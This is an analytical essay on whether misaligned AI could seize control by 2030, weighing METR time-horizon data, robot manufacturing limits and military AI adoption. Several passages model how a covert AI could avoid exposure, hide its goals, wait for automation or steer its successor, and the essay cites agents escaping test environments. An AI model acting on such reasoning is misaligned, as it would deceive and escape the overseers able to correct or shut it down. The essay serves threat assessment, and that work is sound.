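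In early 2025 the best model METR tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about forty times the 2025 figure.

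The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

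METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would matter most for a takeover. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. If so, high-reliability horizons are growing about as fast, though they remain far shorter.

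METR's tasks also differ from most work in that they are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. The new update includes some exceptions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would depend heavily on this sort of judgement, such as guessing what a suspicious general will believe.

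Company data also show limits on reliability. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026). However, The Rundown AI noted that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI published further figures in November (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). Udinmwen reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

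*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete in real work. Ramez Naam estimated from benchmark scores that METR's method would have given the leading models an 80% horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) of 26.7 hours on 1 September. His estimates from internal company data were about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long. When he compared the same models on benchmarks and inside the companies, he still found gaps of 33 and 41 times.

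Part of this gap may arise because some of the tasks researchers request are impossible, an objection Naam himself lists. If 15% of requests are impossible whatever their length, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon falls sharply. Even so, "a working week" does not mean a week of any work a person might do. The planning behind a takeover would look more like the messy work inside a company than like METR's tasks.

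### Rejected papers and finished software

The clearest failures of 2026 came in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and full web access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

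In the logs, both agents failed to recover from their mistakes despite ample warning and resources. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Both abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

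Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Agents have done much better on long tasks with precise instructions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, work that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

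An agent writing a compiler can run it on test programs, see which ones fail and easily try again. Many of its errors therefore do no lasting harm, and the simple arithmetic of 500 steps does not account for this.

Projects like these are evidence against the claim that AI cannot complete very long tasks. They are weaker evidence about takeovers, because nobody can test in advance whether a lie will still be believed next year.

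Computer intrusion lies in between. An attacker gets quick feedback from the machines but in real life must also avoid the people defending them. In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

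Compounding also means that a result like this could improve quickly. A 30% chance of completing 32 steps corresponds to about 96% per step. At 99% per step the chance is 72%, and at 99.9% it is 97%. A small improvement at each step can therefore turn occasional success into near certainty, so today's failure rates should not be very reassuring.

### Retries and secrecy

Defenders of the scenario answer that an unreliable system can try again. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Cotra gives the example of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Someone who can recognise a correct answer can rerun the model until it solves any of the 14.

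The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks that take about two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian's figures, cited by Zhao, repeated runs of a task in METR's data all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If a 5% success rate means that an agent always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, making 60 attempts at a problem is no more likely to solve it than making one.

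Secrecy is a bigger difficulty, since a covert plan cannot fail in public 60 times. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt exposes the system and ends the plan. With no limit on attempts, the chance of succeeding before exposure is s / (s + (1 − s)d). For s = 5%, this is 84% if 1% of failures expose the system, 34% if 10% do, and 10% if half do. An AI system could practise some steps privately, such as writing code or rehearsing conversations with copies of itself, but not getting an army to obey it.

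However, the objection is too strong if it counts every step of a plan as a chance of exposure. Most of what Agent-5 does is good work and good advice, where a mistake would not look suspicious. If only 20 of the 500 steps could give the system away, 99% reliability on each would get it past all 20 of them 82% of the time. Exposure may not end the plan either. OpenBrain's monitors catch Agent-4, but a committee votes to keep using it. How many mistakes a plan can survive therefore depends partly on how people respond when they catch the system.

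### Rapid progress and Patel's argument

Unreliability may also be temporary. If a 40-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a full working year in about 20 months. Under the constant-risk formula, 99% reliability on a year-long task follows about 22 months after that, in 2030. Progress in computer intrusion has been similarly fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

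Progress could accelerate further if AI speeds up AI research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The underlying evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

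In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts much of what sceptics say about present systems. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says it can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't do his video editing. But he argues that AI only needs to be good at the narrow task of AI research to remove its other weaknesses.

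Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many measures of success that a computer can check. These include how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements found this way tend to carry over to other tasks. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used to translate text but also works for images. Patel therefore expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce systems as generally capable as people.

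Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing a measure is most of the work, because a careless choice rewards tricks instead of ability. Patel replies that good measures already exist and that producing the data needed to do better on them mostly takes general machine-learning skill. In a study he funded, better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, neither of which requires expertise in the subjects the text is about.

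The rejected papers are evidence against Patel's argument in the short run, because the agents failed at AI research itself. But his prediction concerns the successors of GPT-6, and the agents were working on open-ended questions, where a computer could not score the results. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts on narrower research tasks that a computer can score, such as optimising small language models. Patel's argument therefore depends on how far such tasks can advance AI research without the judgement that the agents lacked.

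If Patel is right, today's error rates are weak evidence of how reliable the systems that would attempt a takeover would be. Those systems would still have to hide their goals reliably from the people who can shut them down, which his measures do not cover. They might not be able to learn this by trial and error, as a model can when it plays thousands of unfamiliar video games, because their first serious mistake could get them shut down.

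## Experiments, factories and supply chains

An AI system that hid its goals perfectly would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting. In the race ending, robot production goes from almost nothing to a million a month in about a year. People who have worked in laboratories or shipped hardware often find that growth the least believable part of the story.

Their objection is compatible with much of the case for powerful AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three predictions that people often make together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Physical friction is mainly an objection to the third. Someone could accept everything Patel says about AI research and still expect the factories to take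 decades.

An AI system would meet this friction both in finding out what works and in building it.

### Finding out what works

Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence would need very little from the physical world. *Contra EY*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes his best-known illustration, in which an AI orders custom-made molecules over the internet and gets an unwitting person to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves, spread around the planet and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what such a system could do.

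*Contra EY* objects that the plan works only if the designs are right without much trial and error, which human inventors have not managed with anything really new. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Messenger-RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production. Famously fast projects, such as a jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, improved on things engineers already understood. *Contra EY* predicts that AI would need people in its supply chains for at least 30 years.

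These intervals are a poor guide to how long the experiments had to take. *Contra EY* counts 40 years from Einstein's relativity paper to the atomic bomb, but for most of that time nobody was trying to build one. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the bomb followed in less than seven years. An AI system with a clear goal and plenty of money could skip a lot of this idle time, but not all of it. Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, then spent most of 2020 on trials, because the only way to learn whether the vaccine protected people was to give it to them and wait.

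*Contra EY* also cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort on computer chips has risen 18-fold since 1971, while chip density has kept growing at about the same rate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that progress needs more and more researchers, which AI would supply. A limit that holds even with AI has to come from something that extra researchers can't provide.

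Computation can sometimes replace experiments. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that in 2020 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method. *Contra EY* answered that AlphaFold 2 gave only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle complexes of several proteins, or proteins with other molecules attached. AlphaFold 3 handled both kinds of complex in 2024, so much of that answer is out of date. But AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. No such archive exists for molecular machines, because nobody has built them.

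Simulating a machine from the laws of physics would avoid the need for an archive, but exact simulation quickly becomes impossible as the number of particles grows. An exact description of n interacting quantum particles, each with only two possible states, can require 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead. These work very well for some molecules and badly for others, and finding out which often takes an experiment.

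Chaotic systems set another limit, because small errors in measuring their starting point keep doubling. Better measurements therefore extend predictions surprisingly little. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Chaos limits prediction more than control. A pilot can't predict every gust but can correct for each one as it comes. An AI system could often do the same if it had sensors and machinery on the spot.

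Extra intelligence helps much more with some tasks than with others. A bright ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against one. Go, which MIRI uses as an example, rewards extra skill enormously, but a chip designer can't practise as a Go program does. If each test chip takes three months, 40 successive attempts would take ten years. A takeover would involve tasks of all these kinds, and we can't infer much about how far extra intelligence helps with one from how far it helps with another.

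Most projects mix thinking with waiting, and a simple formula shows how the waiting comes to dominate. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on physical work, and let AI do everything else s times faster. Then:

Speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If physical work takes 30% of a ten-year project and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the project still takes about three years. Raising that speedup to a million times would save less than another month. Choosing experiments well enough to halve the number needed would cut the total to about 19 months. A very intelligent system would therefore gain most by needing fewer experiments, and nobody knows how many it could do without.

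### How hard the technologies are

Cotra expects superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they take over research. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, identifies two assumptions behind claims like this. The first is that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far more capable than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that a shortage of excellent workers is the main thing holding technology back, and Epoch AI found that hardly anyone had checked this for particular technologies.

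Epoch AI proposes defining one technology precisely, specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control, and then estimating how long they would take. Engineers have sometimes done the technical part well. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. This example also shows that such a calculation leaves out development time, since Tsiolkovsky could not have learned from his equation that reaching space would take another four decades.

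A common objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI answers that one can model something weaker, such as a billion AI workers that are each only as good as top human experts. If those workers could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still succeed, but people would know much better which extra ability they were arguing about.

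Epoch AI knew of only one public study that met its description. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size in weeks. However, he assumed that the robots were already available.

### Chips, boats and redesigns

George Hotz (2026) argues in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that human slowness is generally not what limits manufacturing. His company, comma, sells a device that he compares in complexity to a mobile phone. He describes suppliers sending the wrong part, a device randomly failing after 20 minutes, and a chip warping in the oven. A boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make even though people are barely involved. Hotz says all this is manageable. He was replying to the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, but his complaint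 also applies to *AI 2027*.

His figure for the boat trip is about right, and his figure for chips is, if anything, slightly low. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who puts the time from raw materials to finished chips at 14 to 24 weeks.

However, these numbers measure delay, which does not limit quantity. Even if each boat takes three weeks to arrive, one can leave every day. Manufacturers hide the long production time of chips by making the same ones continuously, as anonymousaisafety points out, and buyers notice it only when demand suddenly jumps. Delay matters most when each step depends on the result of the one before. If each redesign of a robot takes 13 weeks for chips and three for shipping, ten successive redesigns take 160 weeks, or about three years. Flying the parts would save at most 30 of those weeks.

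So Hotz's point gives strong reason to doubt that a new machine could be invented quickly, but much less reason to doubt that a working one could be copied millions of times. A mature robot industry might even shorten the delays. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that new manufacturing techniques would let a robot economy make far more things locally, without global supply chains. He presents this as good news for defenders, who could use the same techniques to protect themselves.

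### Kaveh's case and the 2030 deadline

The most direct attack on the scenario's timetable comes from *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), by the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh. Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He thinks their writers treat the world as a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always finds a way to win. He argues that, in reality, moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught.

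The point about getting caught only partly applies to *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 has to hide its weapons and intentions, but the build-out is public policy in both countries, and human workers help with it. The point about hauling material is a stronger objection, because Consensus-1 kills people once they are in the way of its expansion. A slower expansion would postpone the killing, though not necessarily the earlier loss of control.

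Robot numbers are one way to check the timetable. Growing from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. That takes ten years if the number doubles every year, and two and a half years if it doubles every three months. The last column of the table starts from the scenario's million robots a month at the end of 2028. It shows how many more robots the factories would build by mid-2030 if monthly production doubled at each pace.

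| Doubling time | From 1 million robots to 1 billion | Robots built by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 273 million |
| 6 months | 5 years | 61 million |
| 1 year | 10 years | 32 million |
| 2 years | 20 years | 24 million |

Even if production stopped growing after 2028, the factories would build 18 million robots by mid-2030. A billion robots by then would be out of reach at any of these speeds, but tens of millions would be possible. The critical assumption is that production reaches a million robots a month so soon.

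### Robot production in late 2026

Tesla has begun early production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Fremont, California. Elon Musk told investors on 21 October that the company had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year, and that reaching this rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

A million a month is twelve times the full capacity of that line, or about 3.6 doublings. If Tesla reached the full rate in October 2027, and output then doubled every three months, it would pass a million a month in about September 2028, slightly ahead of the scenario. If output doubled yearly, it would pass a million a month in 2031. The calculation leaves out other manufacturers and assumes that Tesla meets the most optimistic date Musk gave.

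According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Musk named the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved problems with the Optimus robot, and expects to solve them around the end of 2027. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear. A Tesla engineer also mentioned doubts about the custom gears. Tesla's cars collect data for self-driving, but it has no similar fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them just to practise tasks. Lambert thinks the carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along, but they face the same problems.

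Estimates of how fast a working robot industry could grow differ widely. Researchers at Forethought, a think tank, use the term "industrial explosion" for robots and factories building more robots and factories. In 2025 they estimated that, with existing physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, the whole system could copy itself about once a year, and that better technology would then speed this up. Others point out that fruit flies double their numbers in days. Epoch AI accepts this as proof that physical things can double very fast but considers it weak evidence about AI.

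Durability makes a large difference to these estimates. If each robot, with its share of the factories, makes one copy of itself a year and none wear out, a million robots become a billion in ten years. If a tenth wear out every year, this takes about 11 years, and if half do, 17. If a robot lasts only long enough to make its one copy, the number never grows. Musk's list of problems still to solve includes keeping an Optimus from wearing out after a month of use.

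### How many people the machines need

An AI system that killed everyone in 2030 would then have to keep its own power stations running. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* states that AI could kill people without robots, but couldn't rule a world without people unless it had machinery that ran without them. A system that did not care about its own survival could kill everyone anyway, but it would then shut down too, leaving no AI in control.

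Cotra calls the required state self-sufficient AI, meaning that if a plague killed every human, the AI systems could still run, repair and expand their mines, chip plants, factories and power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree by decades about when this will happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

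Lee's pessimism comes from watching simpler robots. Six years ago he reported on Starship, whose wheeled robots delivered lunch at a university and seemed about to spread everywhere. The hardware worked and the company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo has working self-driving cars but still needs years to expand, because factories and regulatory approval take time. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot that can do everything a person can to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

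Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. If so, progress in AI would make existing robots much more useful, and manufacturers are already producing thousands or tens of thousands of them. Lee stresses touch, battery life and the cost of repairs. He says a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying, and he doubts anyone can predict when this will improve. Tesla's list of problems supports both views. If hands turn out to be the main obstacle, a superintelligence could help design better ones, but it would still have to test them until they wore out to learn how long they last.

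They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that by then AI may learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

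Her first answer is convincing for chip plants, where demand is huge. It is less convincing for their thousands of suppliers because, as the interviewer Clara Collier points out, many have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, which is usually cheaper. That would raise output enormously but still leave AI dependent on people. If a crucial material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, he says somebody has to be there to do what the robots can't.

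Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) argues that people can unplug an AI they are unhappy with, since it needs their electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock. People can physically shut the machinery down, but they might not be able to agree to do it or know when they should, especially once hospitals and banks run on the same systems.

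Lock-out also requires much less than self-sufficiency. Lee accepts that an AI system could in principle make all of a society's high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, though he hopes people would not put up with it. The AI would depend on millions of workers, as a dictator does, but could still hold all the power as long as the workers did not act together. The slow arrival of self-sufficient machines is therefore a much better argument against extinction by 2030 than against lock-out by then.

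### Ways round the delay

Hiring people would save the most time. Billions of workers already have better hands than any robot, and Agent-5 relies on them in the race ending. A system with money and a plausible company behind it would not have to tell them who they were working for. But the workers could stop, so the AI would face less physical friction but would need to keep their trust or obedience.

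Taking over existing factories would be of limited help to an AI because none is fully autonomous, as anonymousaisafety explains in a comment reproduced in *Contra EY*. Even a highly automated plant makes particular products, needs physical changes before it can make others, and relies on people to load materials, move half-finished goods between lines, and assemble or test the products. An AI could instead buy the plant or outbid its customers, and the owners would then retool it willingly. This would avoid the years needed to build a new plant, but ordering parts and changing the machinery would still take months.

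Running experiments in parallel saves time if they don't depend on each other's results. A thousand independent one-week tests take 19 years one after another, but ten weeks in batches of a hundred. If each test depends on the result of the last, twenty tests take twenty weeks no matter how many laboratories are available. More intelligence might reduce the number of tests needed, but it can't make cells divide faster or metal fatigue sooner. Engineers can sometimes get an early answer, though, by testing parts under unusually harsh conditions.

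Together, these replies suggest that 30 years is far too long as a minimum. They give less support to a one-year build-out, because retooling, chip production and redesign each take months and some of that work has to happen in sequence. A few years seems more plausible for a large robot industry that AI directs and human workers build, with government support. Little is known about how long an industry that needs no people at all would take, as the gap between Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty shows.

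An AI system could also wait for people to automate the economy for their own reasons, and act afterwards. This saves no time, but it removes the obstacle. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Cotra describing a similar scenario, in which people hand more and more work to AI agents until governments and armies may fully depend on them, which makes it possible to seize hard power. If that is how it happens, slow factories delay the danger but do little to reduce it.

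Waiting has risks for the AI too. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so a misaligned system that waits may be replaced by a successor with different goals. Researchers may also learn to detect what it is hiding. Agent-4 avoids the first risk by designing Agent-5 to serve it. A system that could not control its successor might take a poor chance now rather than have none later. A hurried attempt would meet all the friction that Kaveh and Hotz describe, and people would be more likely to notice it in advance and survive it.

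### What people would notice

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* holds that ordinary robot factories would be visible, and that people would attack them before the AI could finish. The factories would surely be visible, since mines, power lines and assembly plants are hard to hide from satellites, tax inspectors and neighbours. But it is doubtful that people would attack them in time. Tesla doesn't hide its line, and most people who hear about it think of jobs or share prices. A robot factory serving a misaligned AI would look much the same from outside.

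The number of people needed to keep AI systems running might be a better warning sign. Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production, from mining to maintenance, and track how many workers each step requires. If the total fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep a hostile system running. Nobody has published such a map, though much of the information must already exist inside companies such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

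People would also need to hear about trouble in time to act. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recalls that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, quickly reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave an incomplete account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that events were much worse than the first announcements implied. A delay of two or three months matters little if a build-out takes ten years, but if the number of robots doubles every three months, it could nearly double before the public hears that anything is wrong.

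How much a slow build-out protects people depends on whether they stay alert. If they have a 30% chance each year of discovering the misalignment and stopping the project, their overall chance is 59% over two and a half years and 97% over ten. But they may grow more dependent on the system as it makes them richer. If their yearly chance starts at 30% and halves every year, stretching the build-out from two and a half years to ten raises their overall chance only from 43% to 49%.

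## Whether armies and governments would hand over control

An AI system that could not quickly build its own weapons might try to use the ones armies already have, as Agent-5 does in the race ending. The most detailed case against this part of the story comes from Steckler, who commanded a US Army aviation company and is now a research scholar at GovAI, an AI governance institute. Writing in October 2026, he took the recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies seriously, but doubted that they were early steps towards AI overthrowing governments by force.

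### Three ways to gain hard power

Steckler starts with three preconditions. An AI system would have to want to seize hard power and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He mostly sets the first aside and considers what a system that wanted power could do: take over an existing arsenal, build a new one, or get armies to stand down.

In the usual version of the first route, armies build AI-enabled drones and other weapons, hand control of them to AI, and then lose control of the AI. Steckler cites Khursheed's LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* as a summary of such stories. Steckler's main objection is that the US military is nowhere near having such a force and would need a long time to acquire one.

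To build a new arsenal, the system would need autonomous factories, control of existing automated ones, or enough people willing to do the work. It would face the same delays from chip production, robot hands and supply chains, and Steckler expects the world to become more alert to AI risk in the meantime.

Getting armies to stand down requires the least hardware. An AI system might threaten, extort or cajole leaders into giving the order. It might also gain control of something so dangerous that nobody dares to resist, such as the nuclear arsenal. Soldiers would still have to obey the order, but it would not matter how modern their army was, because a president who trusts an AI adviser can command troops whose rifles contain no electronics. Steckler's evidence is mostly about equipment, so it is much stronger against the first route than against this one.

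### An army that is mostly offline

Steckler counts more than 2 million US troops and about 750 US bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. The US military also has thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate and guard this equipment, and most of it has no internet connection. The troop figure comes from a Pentagon manpower report and includes reservists. The base count comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants to close many of the bases.

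Steckler's company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. This is convincing as a claim about hacking, but helicopters also need fuel, spare parts and orders, and agents with that much control could make all of these scarce. Isolated units could probably defend their bases, but would find it harder to coordinate a counter-attack.

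The military also replaces its equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete. The nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 but was still flying it almost 40 years later.

These examples show that armies are slow to give things up. They are weaker evidence that armies are slow to adopt new things, since the army that kept its horses was also buying tanks. But the old equipment matters a great deal in a takeover, because people could fight a hostile system with any weapon that works without AI.

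Steckler points out that today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI instead of general-purpose models. But software can change much faster than hardware, so a machine that an army buys for a narrow job could later run a more capable program. RAND, a policy research organisation, warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI, but adds that existing security practices could reduce this risk if people applied them properly.

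### Eight barriers to military AI

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the obstacles in more depth. Steckler wrote both this study and the post, so the study is not independent support, but it draws on interviews with US officials, drone makers and Ukrainian soldiers. It uses autonomous drones as a test case and sorts the obstacles into eight groups. The last column of the table gives his view of what would happen in a total war against an equal opponent.

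| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The best object-detection models do about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with the ageing Shadow drone after units had started leaving it behind | Resistance fades once the consequences become real |
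| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Procedures speed up |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first obstacles to fall |
| Industry | Many drones on a Pentagon approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers | Output rises, but missing components take years to replace |
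| Testing | The Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter flew in 2013 but did not get clearance for operations until 2019 | Testing speeds up, but commanders still demand basic reliability |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis | Still highly complex |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals speed up, but people still authorise force |

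Steckler gives the example of the Army's fitness test, which took 12 years to replace. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the Pentagon as slow. Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks, while much of the Pentagon struggles to do so with far more time and money. Reorganisation may not help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* predicts that moving the department's AI leadership into its research office will create new bureaucratic barriers.

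Adoption is slow outside armies too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and people's decisions to adopt those products, each of which happens at its own speed. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control.

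Adoption is especially slow where errors are costly. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has been through this has good reason to ask for better evidence about the next tool, and collecting that evidence takes time however capable the tool is. Kapoor has since co-written the 2026 study of AI agents' research papers, which supports the related point that success on benchmarks may not carry over to open-ended work.

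Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their point about harmful errors applies quite well to weapons, since a commander whose drones attack friendly troops will stop using them. But waiting five years for better evidence is riskier for an army than for a hospital, because the army may lose a war in the meantime.

### Pressure from rivals

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that people will be so worried about safety that they put off using advanced AI for decades. In military affairs, the strongest reason to doubt this claim is competition. Institutions can trust AI because they depend on it, as well as because they are confident in it, and a general who distrusts an AI system may still use it because the enemy has one. Steckler's third precondition, that people are careless, may therefore be unnecessary, since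 each government could make a defensible decision at every step and still end up without effective checks.

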